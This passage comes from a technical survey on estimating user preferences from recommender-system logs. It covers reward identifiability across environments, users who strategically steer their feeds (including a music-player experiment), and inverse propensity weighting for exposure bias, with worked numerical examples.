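The comparison of two click rates is a simple case of a general result. Suppose an analyst observes the same reward at work in two environments, which differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both. Subtracting one log-probability from the other removes the reward:

log π(a | s) − log π̃(a | s) = γE[v(s′)] − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] − v(s) + ṽ(s)

The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. With n states and k actions, this gives n × k linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of v and ṽ. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments are different enough, the equations determine the value functions, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

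For example, suppose a feed shows only cat videos and recipes. The discount factor is 0.9, and the user believes that the next item will be a cat video with probability 0.9 after clicking on one and 0.1 after ignoring one. The future loss of 2 from clicking must then equal 0.9 × 0.8 times the difference in value between seeing a recipe and seeing a cat video, so that difference is about 2.8. Clicking on a cat video is worth 1 more than ignoring it, yet the user would much rather have been shown a recipe. Knowing the 2.8 difference, the analyst can use the formula for r to find the reward for every action in both states, up to one overall constant.

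*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition for two environments to be different enough in terms of shaping, which means adding terms of the form γE[v(s′)] − v(s) to a reward. If one can shape the reward in each environment so that the two results are identical, the reward is not identifiable. This happens, for example, if the user's actions have no effect on the feed in either environment. Logs from two such environments show how much the user prefers clicking on a cat to ignoring it, and likewise for a recipe, but not whether the user would rather see a cat or a recipe.

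A known end date can take the place of a second environment. If a user knows that the service will delete their account on Friday, they have less reason to worry about clicks flooding their feed as Friday approaches, and their last clicks reflect only immediate value. Cao and colleagues show that the logs determine such a user's reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same throughout, the analyst knows what the final state is worth to the user, and the user's actions can lead to sufficiently varied paths through the states. Ordinary sessions don't meet these conditions, since users decide when to stop and the system still has their history the next day.

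### What economists assume

Economists met the same problem when they modelled decisions about schooling, retirement and having children. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person picks one option in each period and weighs its effect on later periods. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out what an analyst has to fix in advance before the data can determine the rest:

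- the discount factor;
- the distribution of the random element in choices, which in our case is the one that produces the logit formula;
- the present and future value of one reference option, in every state.

Given these, exactly one set of utilities fits the data, but if the analyst picks different values, a different set fits just as well. A discount factor of 0 can always fit the data, so no log of this kind can prove that a user looks ahead.

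For a recommender, the natural reference option is to ignore the item, and an analyst might set its value to 0 in every state. With a known discount factor, one log would then be enough to determine what the user wants. But this is a strong assumption, because it implies that ignoring an unwanted cat video is no worse than ignoring an unwanted recipe, which would be false for the user with the flooded feed.

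An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some variable affects a person's future but not a particular part of their present payoff. Magnac and Thesmar use one to estimate the discount factor. For a choice between clicking and ignoring under the logit rule, their equation becomes

L(x) − γD(x) = U(x)

L(x) is the log-odds of a click in state x. The quantity −log P(ignore) measures how much the user gains from choosing freely instead of having to ignore an item, and D(x) is how much a click in state x changes the expected value of that quantity at the next step. The analyst can compute both L and D from the log. U(x) is the advantage of clicking now and ignoring the next item over ignoring both, if the user chooses freely after that. If U is the same in two states, the discount factor γ is the difference in L divided by the difference in D. For instance, if L differs by 0.45 and D by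 0.5, γ is 0.9.

Two such states are hard to find in a recommender. U includes a click's lasting effects on the feed, so the analyst has to assume that those effects are worth the same in both states, when their value is what is in dispute. Even if the assumption holds, the method yields γ and U but not the immediate value of the item. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add that, contrary to common intuition, exclusion restrictions do not in general determine a single discount factor. They do limit the choices the model allows, so data can contradict them.

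### Noisy and perfect choices

All these results rely on the user being somewhat inconsistent. A user who always took the better option would never click on the cat video before the change and would always click on it afterwards. An analyst could then conclude only that the value of watching lies between 0 and the harm from the flood. When the user is inconsistent, the click rate also helps show how much better one option is than the other.

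*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a related question for users whose choices affect one another, such as drivers using a route guidance system. The system privately suggests an action to each user and observes whether they follow it. Users know the probabilities with which the system makes its suggestions, so each user can also infer something from their own suggestion about what the others are likely to do.

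Suppose the system suggests route A to a driver for whom route B is three minutes faster if the bridge is clear and one minute slower if it is crowded. On average, the driver saves time by switching to B if the probability that the bridge is clear is above 1/4. The system can vary that probability by changing its suggestions to other drivers, and so find the probability at which this driver starts to switch. From this it can infer that the possible gain is three times the possible loss, but not how many minutes either one is.

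What the system can learn from such tests depends on how users respond. Under quantal response, as Alanqary and colleagues define it, a user may switch to any action that is at least as good as the suggested one. The system can then compare every pair of actions and recover each user's utilities up to a positive affine change, so it cannot determine the scale or the zero point. Halving the error takes a fixed number of additional rounds of suggestions. Under best response, users always take the best action, and a larger set of utilities fits their choices. As the bridge becomes more likely to be clear, the best route might change from A to B and then from B to C. The switching points show how A compares with B and how B compares with C, but not how large the first difference is relative to the second.

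This result does not carry over directly to an interaction log. Quantal response usually means that every action has some chance of being chosen, but here users never switch to something worse. The system can also try any pattern of suggestions, while an analyst has only the suggestions the platform showed. And although these users anticipate one another's behaviour, they don't try to influence what the system learns about them, unlike the user who avoids the cat video.

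### When the user may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the rule that turns reward into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider an analyst who knows neither the reward nor this rule, which they call the planner. The planner includes any biases and mistakes that affect how the agent acts on its reward. The analyst sees only the behaviour that the planner and reward produce together.

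Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme examples. A person might want nothing and act purely out of habit. They might want only to do exactly what they do, and succeed. Or they might hate everything they do and have a planner that always picks the worst option. More generally, if a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so does the opposite planner paired with the opposite reward.

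Observing the user in more environments doesn't remove this last ambiguity. Another user might dislike the cat video (−1), welcome a flood of cat videos (+2), and tend to choose the worse of two options. Before the change, clicking has a net value of +1 for this user, who therefore clicks 27% of the time. After the change, clicking has a value of −1, and this user clicks 73% of the time. The user who likes the video and fears the flood clicks at the same rates.

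Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what the user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, the three extreme explanations are nearly as short as the shortest explanation that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds little or nothing to the length. In the cat example, the two accounts differ only in their signs.

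They also conjecture that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify the strength of every bias, people disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple method despite centuries of trying. These reasons don't settle the matter. Human behaviour is itself complicated, so the reasonable explanation could be long and still be the shortest one available. It contains information about biases that the behaviour alone does not, but this need not make it longer. For example, a short program that prints the first million prime numbers also contains a method for finding the next one.

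Another objection is that the same argument would make simplicity a poor guide in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists divide the history of the world into laws and initial conditions, and they too could choose a trivial division, with a "law" that lists everything that happens. The analogy is weakest for the reversed explanation. A new experiment can usually expose a wrong division in physics, but a reversed planner with a reversed reward predicts the same behaviour as the original pair in every environment.

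In practice, the modest assumption that people tend to choose what they want rules out the reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they cannot be learned from observation alone. They hope that, given a few of these assumptions, the rest can be inferred from data. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, which suggests that they share some of these assumptions.

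*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences, beliefs and biases together in a small simulated world. It assumes that people plan but may hold false beliefs or give too much weight to the near future. A few actions often fit several sets of preferences, so the method assigns a probability to each possible explanation. These probabilities show how much uncertainty the log leaves, but only across the kinds of error that the model includes.

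### Could A/B tests supply the second system?

Platforms routinely run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of the service. If two versions respond differently to clicks, they look like the two environments that the theorem of Cao and colleagues requires. Using these tests is attractive because the platform already has the logs.

The versions have to differ in how a user's actions affect later recommendations, and a new page layout might not change that. A small difference is also of little use because, as Cao and colleagues warn, errors in the estimated probabilities can then dominate the result. In the feed of cats and recipes, suppose that a click raised the chance of another cat by one percentage point instead of 80. The log-odds in the two versions would differ by 0.025, and measuring that difference to within about 10% would take some 1.6 million choices in each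 version, more than any single user makes.

Pooling users creates a different error. Suppose half of them value the cat video at 3 and half at −1, and a flood lowers the value of clicking by 2 for all of them. Together they click 39% of the time when they expect the flood and 61% when they don't. The log-odds are −0.45 and 0.45, so the analyst estimates the reduction at 0.9, less than half the true figure. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but users within each group still differ, so the error remains. The analyst could avoid it by observing the same users in both versions and estimating each user's reward separately.

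Users also have to understand the version they are in. Magnac and Thesmar assume that people know the true transition probabilities, which they call a strong assumption. Platforms seldom explain their tests. If the second version ignores clicks but nobody tells the user, the click rate stays at 27%. An analyst who knows that clicks have no effect there would conclude that watching the video is worth −1. The identical click rate in the first version would seem to confirm that the user isn't acting strategically. To avoid this, the platform would have to change users' beliefs along with the algorithm. Cen and colleagues changed only the beliefs in their experiment, giving participants different descriptions of the algorithm while drawing everyone's songs at random.

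Finally, the reward has to be the same in both versions. This fails if the system changes what people like. Suppose that several months in the second version raise the value of a cat video from 1 to 1.5. The log-odds are then −1 in the first version and 1.5 in the second, and an analyst who assumes a fixed reward concludes that the video was always worth 1.5 and that the user assigned a flood a penalty of 2.5. Both numbers are wrong, and the analyst can't tell from the two click rates. With more than two actions in each state, there are more equations than unknowns, so some changes in taste would make the equations inconsistent, but others would still look like a change in the expected penalty.

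A shorter test leaves less time for tastes to change, but it also gives users less time to learn how the new version responds to them. An analyst who needs the longer test has to estimate both the reward and how it changes during the test.

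## How do users change their behaviour to steer the system, and can an estimator correct for it?

Strategic skips look like dislikes in a log, as in the cat-video example, so logs alone cannot show how many people steer their feeds. Researchers have tried to find out through surveys and a laboratory experiment.

### A music player with random songs

Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting a song, and recruited 750 people online to use it. They excluded 28 people with technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extreme, leaving 657. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The player drew songs at random from a bank of 196 hits in 16 genres, so nothing a participant did affected the next song.

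At the start, the researchers told a random half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people like in general. Everyone then used the player as they would use a service such as Spotify. Before the second session, some participants heard that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some heard that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest heard nothing new. The researchers also assigned these messages at random, which made six groups in all.

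A naive user would behave the same way in every group. The table gives the differences in the second session, with 95% intervals calculated from the reported standard errors:

| Comparison | Behaviour | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message about likes, against no message | Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Message about listening time, against no message | Likes and dislikes | −3.0 | −4.4 to −1.6 |
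| Expecting recommendations, against not | Likes and dislikes | +3.6 | 2.2 to 5.0 |
| Expecting recommendations, against not | Skips in a song's first five seconds | +3.0 | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| Expecting recommendations, against not | Other clicks on the player | +6.9 | 1.8 to 12.0 |
| Expecting recommendations, against not | Average listening time per song | −24% | −35% to −11% |

Participants who got the message about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, and those who got the message about listening time rated 6.4. The ratio is about 1.8, though the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The messages also changed the share of participants who rated at most one song, which was 15% with no message, 4% after the message about likes and 23% after the message about listening time. An analyst who counted only likes as signs of preference would find far fewer preferences in the group that got the message about listening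 time, even though participants were assigned to groups at random.

The messages had no clear effect on average listening time or early skips. They may have affected how much listening time varied from song to song, which fell after the message about likes and rose after the message about listening time. People would produce this pattern if they used listening time as a signal only when they thought the algorithm tracked it. Neither change is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06 for each).

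### Strategy or cooperation?

People in experiments often do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who hears that an algorithm tracks likes may press the like button just to be helpful.

Cen and colleagues reply that participants saw only one description of the study's purpose, which didn't explain the algorithm, so they could hardly have guessed what the researchers expected. They also point to changes in behaviour that no message mentioned, such as the drop in likes after the message about listening time. Finally, age groups responded differently. The prospect of recommendations added 5.6 early skips among participants under 35 but only 1.3 among older ones, who increased their likes and dislikes instead.

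The reply is convincing for the promise of recommendations but less so for the messages. Participants who are told that an algorithm will give more weight to listening time learn that likes will matter less, and a helpful participant would adjust just as a strategic one would. The difference in early skips by age is significant (p = 0.03), but the difference in likes and dislikes is not.

The results also pose a problem for the strategic explanation. A person who expects no recommendations has no feed to improve, so the messages should have mattered mainly to participants who did expect them. Instead, the messages changed how often participants used the like and dislike buttons by about the same proportion in both halves of the sample, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a response only among those expecting recommendations. Cen and colleagues call this surprising, though they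 had anticipated that some people might plan ahead out of habit because they had learned to manage their feeds elsewhere. It is also possible that participants just wanted to express their tastes and did so through whichever channel the algorithm used.

Under all of these explanations, people with the same tastes produced different logs because they believed different things about the algorithm, so the exogeneity assumption fails. But an analyst can't treat the extra likes as a measure of how much participants valued future recommendations.

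Cen and colleagues did not fit a reward function to the data, and their published totals combine likes and dislikes, so they don't show how wrong an estimated reward would have been. If participants had rated more songs in line with their tastes, an estimate of which songs they preferred might even have improved, but liking songs they couldn't stand would have made it worse. At least one participant wanted to hear more punk and gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated by the band Blink-182.

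### How common is steering?

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions, on average labelling 47% of participants as definitely strategising on real platforms, 28% as not doing so, and the rest as unclear. The 47% is a rough figure, because its standard deviation across sessions was 19 percentage points and the question included examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree.

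The answers suggest that no single adjustment would correct everyone's log. Some people don't press like on songs they enjoy because they don't want a feed full of them, while others press like on mediocre songs by a favourite artist to keep that artist in rotation. One person presses like on videos they don't enjoy and dislike on videos they do, to stay unpredictable. Several use private browsing or keep separate accounts, so part of their behaviour is missing from the main log.

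Self-reports may also miss steering that people don't notice. Participants who said they had not changed their behaviour during the study still rated about two more songs after the message about likes than participants who got no message.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) also reports, from a large online survey, that people choose content partly to influence later recommendations. By contrast, the research agenda *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will not behave strategically, because they have a limited understanding of such systems, and that any strategic behaviour will be mostly cooperative, such as supporting a favourite creator.

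The two views are compatible, because a person who steers the system once a month would count as strategic in a survey even though almost all of their logged responses would be naive. An estimator depends on the share of responses that are strategic, which the surveys don't measure because they count people. The music experiment can't establish that share for a real platform either.

### Naive and strategic policies

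To say exactly what an estimator gets wrong, we need definitions. Let Z be an item, B the user's response to it, and U(Z, B) the immediate payoff to the user. In the model behind the experiment, the naive policy is

π_naive(Z) = the response B that maximises U(Z, B)

and the strategic policy is

π_strat = the policy π that maximises E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

Here T is the number of interactions, and the expectation is based on the algorithm the user believes the system uses. The naive policy includes neither T nor the algorithm. The two policies are the same when T = 1. The experiment's messages were meant to change the user's belief about the algorithm, and the promise of recommendations was meant to increase T.

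Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, replace the sum with the feed that the user ends up with in the long run. Their platform starts with a list of possible user types and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule after every response. A strategic user picks the behaviour rule q that maximises

min over μ of E[U(Z, B) − λ · d(q, q_naive)]

where μ ranges over the beliefs the platform might settle on if the user follows q. The distance d measures how far q departs from naive behaviour, and λ is the effort of departing from it. Taking the minimum means that the user prepares for the worst of these outcomes. Because only the final feed counts, a platform in this model can't discourage steering by waiting longer before it uses new data.

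### When steering helps the platform and when it misleads

In the paper's main example, a platform recognises horror fans, comedy fans and people who watch both. Suppose it has ten horror films and ten comedies, and a user likes eight of the horror films and five of the comedies. If the user is naive and clicks on all 13, the platform classifies them as someone who watches both and shows all 20 films equally often. The user then clicks on 65% of recommendations. A strategic user ignores every comedy, including the five they like. The platform classifies them as a horror fan and shows almost nothing but horror, so the click rate rises to 80%.

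Both sides gain, since the platform wants clicks and the user wants films they like. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that when the algorithm stays fixed and the two sides have the same payoffs, strategic behaviour never leaves the platform worse off than naive behaviour. The proof also covers some cases where the payoffs only partly agree, including this one. But the estimate of the user's tastes has got worse, because the log now records the user turning down every comedy.

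The platform makes that error when it uses the log to plan a change. For example, it might plan to stop showing gory and crude films, which would remove seven of the eight horror films the user likes and all five comedies the user dislikes. Based on the log, the platform expects the user to keep watching only horror. The user likes just one of the three remaining horror films, so the platform predicts that the click rate will fall from 80% to 33%. But the user likes all five remaining comedies. If the platform makes the change, the user starts clicking on comedies and ignoring horror, the platform reclassifies them as a comedy fan, and the click rate rises to 100%. If the platform relied on its prediction, it would cancel a change that suits both it and the user.

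Such errors can be nearly as large as the range of possible payoffs allows, even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform's user models can describe any behaviour almost exactly. The theorem shows that this happens for some user and some new algorithm, not that it is typical. With naive users, the prediction error shrinks towards zero as the user models become more detailed, provided that the new algorithm treats similar users similarly.

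More detailed user models can lower the platform's payoff when users are strategic. The horror fan's disguise works because the platform has no category that fits the disguised behaviour better. If the platform adds a closer category that leads to a worse feed, the user has to behave even less naturally to get a good feed, and both sides may lose.

A live test of a new algorithm can also mislead. Cen and colleagues describe a case where a new algorithm raises the number of likes. Users might be enjoying the recommendations less and pressing "like" more often to push the algorithm towards something better, but a platform would normally take the increase as a success.

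### Standing out in the first few choices

Haupt and colleagues model how a recommender system and a new user interact. The system first commits to a recommendation policy. It then shows some content during a cold start phase, when it has little information about the user, and the user chooses what to consume with later recommendations in mind. The model is a noisy version of what economists call a signalling game, in which one side acts to reveal or conceal information that the other side lacks.

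An invented example shows why users in such a game exaggerate what distinguishes them. Suppose 90% of a music service's listeners are pop fans, who value a pop song at 1 and a folk song at 0. The other 10% are folk fans, who value a folk song at 1 and a pop song at 0.5. The service opens with one pop hit, then plays ten songs in the genre the listener is more likely to prefer. If everyone listens to the hit, the service can't tell the two groups apart and plays pop to all of them, so a folk fan's total is 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.5. But pop fans gain nothing by skipping the hit, so a folk fan who skips it is identified as one and gets ten folk songs, worth 10.

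The folk fans therefore skip a song they would have enjoyed. An analyst who reads the log literally concludes that they dislike pop, when they actually value it half as much as folk. Cen and colleagues summarise the general result of Haupt and colleagues as showing that users accentuate their differences from people with other tastes, and that this affects minorities in particular. In the example, the folk fans have to give up a song to be recognised, while the pop fans get what they want without changing their behaviour.

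Accidental skips by pop fans can make folk fans harder to identify. If 5% of pop fans skip the hit by accident, those skippers make up 4.5% of all listeners, so someone who skips is still more likely to be a folk fan. If more than about 11% of pop fans skip it by accident, most skips come from pop fans. The service then plays pop to everyone, and folk fans can no longer identify themselves by skipping.

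### How far ahead must a user plan?

Users who steer give up something now for a later benefit, so steering requires patience. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much. In the model, the user decides deliberately whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. There are two kinds of item, tempting ones (a) that hold attention longer and more rewarding ones (b). Within a single session, the algorithm maximises engagement and updates its estimate of the user's type after each interaction.

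Suppose a holds the user for 20 minutes and b for 10. The algorithm prefers to show a to this user unless they refuse it more than half the time, which would bring its average below 10 minutes. Other users matter too. If enough people are happy with a, the algorithm opens with a whatever our user does. The user can then refuse it, get nothing now and receive b from the next step on, or accept it and keep receiving a. With rewards r(a) and r(b) and discount factor γ, refusing is better if

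γ · r(b) / (1 − γ) > r(a) / (1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ > r(a)/r(b). Shirali expresses this in terms of the user's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that the user takes into account:

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If b is worth 1, the user has to look more than 5 steps ahead when a is worth 0.8, and more than 20 when a is worth 0.95. The required horizon is longest when the items are nearly equal in value, which is also when the user loses least per step by accepting a instead of b.

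Because of this threshold, users with identical rewards can behave differently. Suppose two users both value b at 1 and a at 0.8, but one has γ = 0.75 (an effective horizon of 4 steps) and the other has γ = 0.85 (about 6.7 steps). The less patient user always accepts a, and the more patient one refuses it. An analyst who assumes that both are naive will wrongly conclude that one likes a and the other dislikes it.

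An extra button can make steering easier. Suppose users can click a button to show that they don't want items like *a*, and clicking takes 0.1 units of effort. A user can then send the signal while still accepting *a* just under half the time, instead of giving it up entirely. With the numbers above, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. If clicking took no effort, the horizon would still be 3 steps, because the user has to keep refusing *a* at least half the time to make it unprofitable. These results are theoretical and assume that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves.

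### Steering other people's feeds

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses steering as a collective activity, in which groups of users misreport what they like to change what a system amplifies. In its survey of 100 people, most believed that their interactions affect what they see later, and a smaller majority believed that they also affect what other people see. Thirty-two had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. One wanted to increase the reach of users in need. Of 20 who had avoided content for this purpose, two did not want others to find out that the system had recommended it to them.

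Collective steering can distort the estimated tastes of people who take no part in it, because many recommenders estimate a person's tastes partly from those of similar people. Suppose a system recommends a charity's videos to a group of 100 similar users if at least 20 of them press "like". Ten users press "like" because they enjoy the videos. Another ten find the videos dull but press "like" because they want the charity to reach more people. The system then shows the videos to all 100 users and estimates the group's interest at twice the true figure.

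Modelling users as forward-looking would not correct this error if the reward function covered only their own feeds. The second ten users' likes would be misread as a wish to see more of the charity's videos themselves. To explain those likes correctly, the reward function would have to include the effect on other people.

### Correcting for what users believe

An analyst can extend inverse reinforcement learning to strategic users by replacing the system's actual transition probabilities with the ones users expect. The planning equations then separate the immediate value of a response from its expected effect on the feed. Logs don't record those expectations, so the analyst has to measure them with a survey or influence them in an experiment. Even so, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry doubt this will work on a large platform, where users differ from one another, have reasons the platform can't observe,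 and could face a huge variety of feeds. The music experiment collected participants' beliefs about how platforms choose content but did not use them to estimate a reward.

Randomising what users are told about the algorithm could supply the second click rate that the cat-video example needed, but the estimate depends on how much people believe the message. Suppose listening to a guilty-pleasure song is worth 0.8 more to someone than skipping it, but they expect listening to make their future recommendations worse by 1.2, so their log-odds of listening are −0.4. If a message that listening no longer affects recommendations only halved the expected harm, the log-odds would rise to 0.2, and an analyst who assumed full belief would wrongly take 0.2 as the song's value. If a survey showed that the expected harm had halved, the analyst could double the 0.6 rise to get the full harm of 1.2, then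 add that to −0.4 to recover the correct value of 0.8.

Cen and colleagues have tested the messages on people, but they have not tested this correction. Their experiment shows that a message of a sentence or two can change behaviour. To test the correction, researchers would have to estimate each song's value from the responses to different messages and compare those estimates with an independent measure of enjoyment.

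On a live platform, the messages could also change the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment with a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign prompted, and users were still more engaged after it ended. The study didn't concern deliberate steering, but a message meant to reveal users' tastes could have a similar side effect. A platform could avoid this by keeping the responses out of its training data, which would also make the message true if it said that listening would not affect recommendations.

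### Removing the reason to steer

A platform could instead change the system so that people have less reason to steer. It might try tracking something that users don't yet control, such as how fast they scroll. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry warn that users who find out will start to manage their scrolling too, so the platform will have to keep looking for new signals.

A more open approach is for a service to promise that it will learn only from controls such as a "more like this" button and ignore what people play. Playing a song would then reflect its immediate value, and pressing the button would reflect a wish for similar songs. A listener could enjoy a guilty pleasure without asking for more. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* predicts that letting users state their preferences, and having the system explain its recommendations, would reduce users' incentive to manipulate the system.

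The music experiment offers a little support. After participants heard that likes would count for more, their listening times varied less between songs, as if they had stopped using listening time to send signals. But this is the borderline result mentioned earlier, and participants were not told that listening would be ignored. The experiment also did not include a separate training control. On a real service, many people might never use such a control, since they rarely press "like" now, and the platform would give up most of its data.

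Cen, Ilyas and Mądry propose a more general standard. They call a platform κ-trustworthy if users can do no better by steering than by behaving naively, and naive behaviour gives them a long-run payoff of at least κ. The second condition is needed because a platform that showed everyone videos they hated would also give them no reason to steer. To move towards this standard, they recommend that platforms make it easy to give feedback and let users choose among several algorithms. Someone who wants calm music at work and loud music at home could then switch algorithms instead of keeping two accounts.

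For new users, an abstract for a talk at Caltech's Linde Institute lists three changes that Haupt and colleagues propose:

- base recommendations on a prior, that is, on assumptions about preferences formed in advance;
- tell users that the system will not learn from content that everybody likes;
- begin with content that is fairly personalised but that the user will probably enjoy.

In the folk example, the second change would let folk fans play the pop hit without losing their folk recommendations, but only if the service had another way to recognise them. It could offer a folk song first, since only folk fans would play it. The case for all three changes rests on the theoretical model, and neither the changes nor the κ-trustworthy standard has been tested on people.

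Any such policy works only if users know about it and believe it. A platform could test its policy by repeating the music experiment on its own service. If users know that steering no longer benefits them, telling them which signals the algorithm uses should not change which songs they play or skip.

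## How does what the system shows and predicts distort the record?

Interaction logs are distorted even when users never try to steer the system and their tastes stay the same. The system determines which items users can respond to, retrains on responses that its own recommendations prompted, and may show users a predicted rating before they enter their own.

### Who saw the film

Suppose half of a service's users value a film at 5 stars and half at 1, so the true mean is 3. The system can partly tell the two groups apart, so it shows the film to 80% of the first and 20% of the second. Everyone who sees it rates it honestly. Out of 100 users, the log holds 40 ratings of 5 and 10 ratings of 1, with a mean of 4.2. More data won't correct the error, because a million users would produce the same mean.

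The probability that a rating appears in the log is its propensity. Inverse propensity weighting gives each rating a weight of one divided by its propensity, so that each person from the under-represented group also stands in for those who never saw the film:

| Value of the film | Users | Ratings in the log | Propensity | Weight | Weighted stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 250 |
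| 1 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 50 |

The weighted stars add up to 300, which is 3 for each of the 100 users.

Statisticians had long used such weights in surveys and medical studies. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied them to recommender systems, where showing someone an item resembles giving a patient a drug: the analyst learns the outcome only for people who received it. They use the weights to measure how far a system's predictions are from users' true ratings:

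estimated error = (1 / (U · I)) · Σ δ(y, ŷ) / p

U is the number of users and I is the number of items. The sum is over the ratings in the log, δ(y, ŷ) is the gap between a true rating y and the prediction ŷ, and p is the propensity, the probability that a rating appears in the log. Each logged rating is weighted by 1/p, so every rating counts once on average.

To test the formula, Schnabel and colleagues filled in the missing ratings of 944 MovieLens users and treated the complete matrix as the truth. They then revealed about 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear than low ones. One set of predictions wrongly gave 5 stars to some films that users would rate 1, and its true average error was 0.102. A second set gave 5 stars to the same number of films that users would rate 4, and its true average error was 0.026. Averaging the errors over the visible ratings without weights gave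 0.011 for the first set and 0.173 for the second. The worse predictions looked far better because one-star ratings seldom appeared. The weighted estimates were 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

The researchers also trained a standard rating predictor with and without the weights, and tested it on real ratings of randomly chosen items. On songs from Yahoo, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. On coats that 290 people had browsed in a mock online shop, it cut the error by 9%, from 1.20 to 1.09. For the songs, the researchers had set aside 5% of the random ratings to estimate the propensities, which contributed to the large gain. For the coats, they used only facts such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour.

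### When weighting fails

If the system never shows the film to the second group, no weight can recover their ratings. The calculation in the table would give 250/100 = 2.5, which in effect counts each missing rating as zero stars. Schnabel and colleagues therefore assume that every propensity is above zero. A recommender that always shows its top-ranked items breaks this assumption for nearly everything else in the catalogue, unless it also shows some items at random.

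A platform that randomises its own recommendations knows the propensities. Everyone else has to estimate them, and errors carry over into the result. An analyst who took the second group's propensity to be 0.4 instead of 0.2 would get a mean of 2.75. Propensities can be estimated with Bayes' rule. Five-star ratings make up 80% of the log, half of all users left a rating, and half of all users value the film at 5, so the propensity of a five-star rating is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8. This calculation uses the true share of users who value the film at 5, and an analyst who knew that share would not need the log. But one small random sample, pooled over all items, can supply weights for thousands of items, provided that a five-star opinion is about as likely to be logged for one item as for another. Rough estimates can be good enough. In the MovieLens simulation, weighting with poor propensities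 never did worse than not weighting.

Causes of exposure that the log doesn't record are harder to correct for. Suppose the log records only users' ages, and people of every age are equally divided over the film. The analyst finds that half of the users of each age saw it, sets every propensity to 0.5, and gets 4.2 again. The estimated propensities are correct for each age, so checking them against the log reveals no problem. Schnabel and colleagues give the example of a friend's recommendation, which affects what someone watches but isn't in the data.

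Weighting can also be correct on average but unreliable. If the system shows the film to only 2% of the second group, on average one of its 50 members will rate it, with a weight of 50. There is a 36% chance that nobody does, which gives an estimated mean of 2.5, while two ratings give 3.5. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users. This usually makes estimates steadier, but here it would give 5 with no ratings from the second group and 2.3 with two. Capping the weights at 10 would reduce the swings in the original estimate but lower its average from 3 to 2.6.

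Later work has concentrated on these weaknesses. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) lists methods that reduce the variance, cope with sparse data, or add a small set of unbiased ratings. It also covers doubly robust estimation, which uses a model to predict every user's rating and corrects the predictions with the weighted ratings. If the model predicts 5 for the first group and 2 for the second, the average prediction is 3.5. The ten low ratings in the log are each 1 below the prediction and have a weight of 5, which lowers the mean by 0.5 to the correct 3. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right, but a hidden cause of exposure can make both wrong.

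More accurate rating predictions don't always produce better recommendations. *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) simulated systems that ask users about broad topics. Weighting to correct for selection bias reduced the error in predicted ratings even when the bias was mild, but with mild bias an unweighted method ranked the items better.

### Exposure and the reward estimate

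Most logs contain views and clicks instead of ratings, which changes what an analyst should correct for. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that a user's selection of an item is then the outcome to be predicted. Weighting by the probability that a person watched a film would remove the evidence that they wanted to watch it. The analyst needs to correct only for the probability that the system offered the film.

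In maximum-entropy IRL, this correction is a factor in the probability of each session. If q(ζ) is how often the system offers session ζ, then

P(ζ | θ) ∝ q(ζ) · exp(θ · φ(ζ))

In the earlier news example, with an average of 1.5 news items per session, the estimated weight of 0.83 assumed that sessions with 0, 1 and 2 items were equally available. If the system offers two-news sessions twice as often as the others, the probabilities are in the ratio 1 : x : 2x², where x is exp(θ), and matching the average gives

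(x + 4x²) / (1 + x + 2x²) = 1.5

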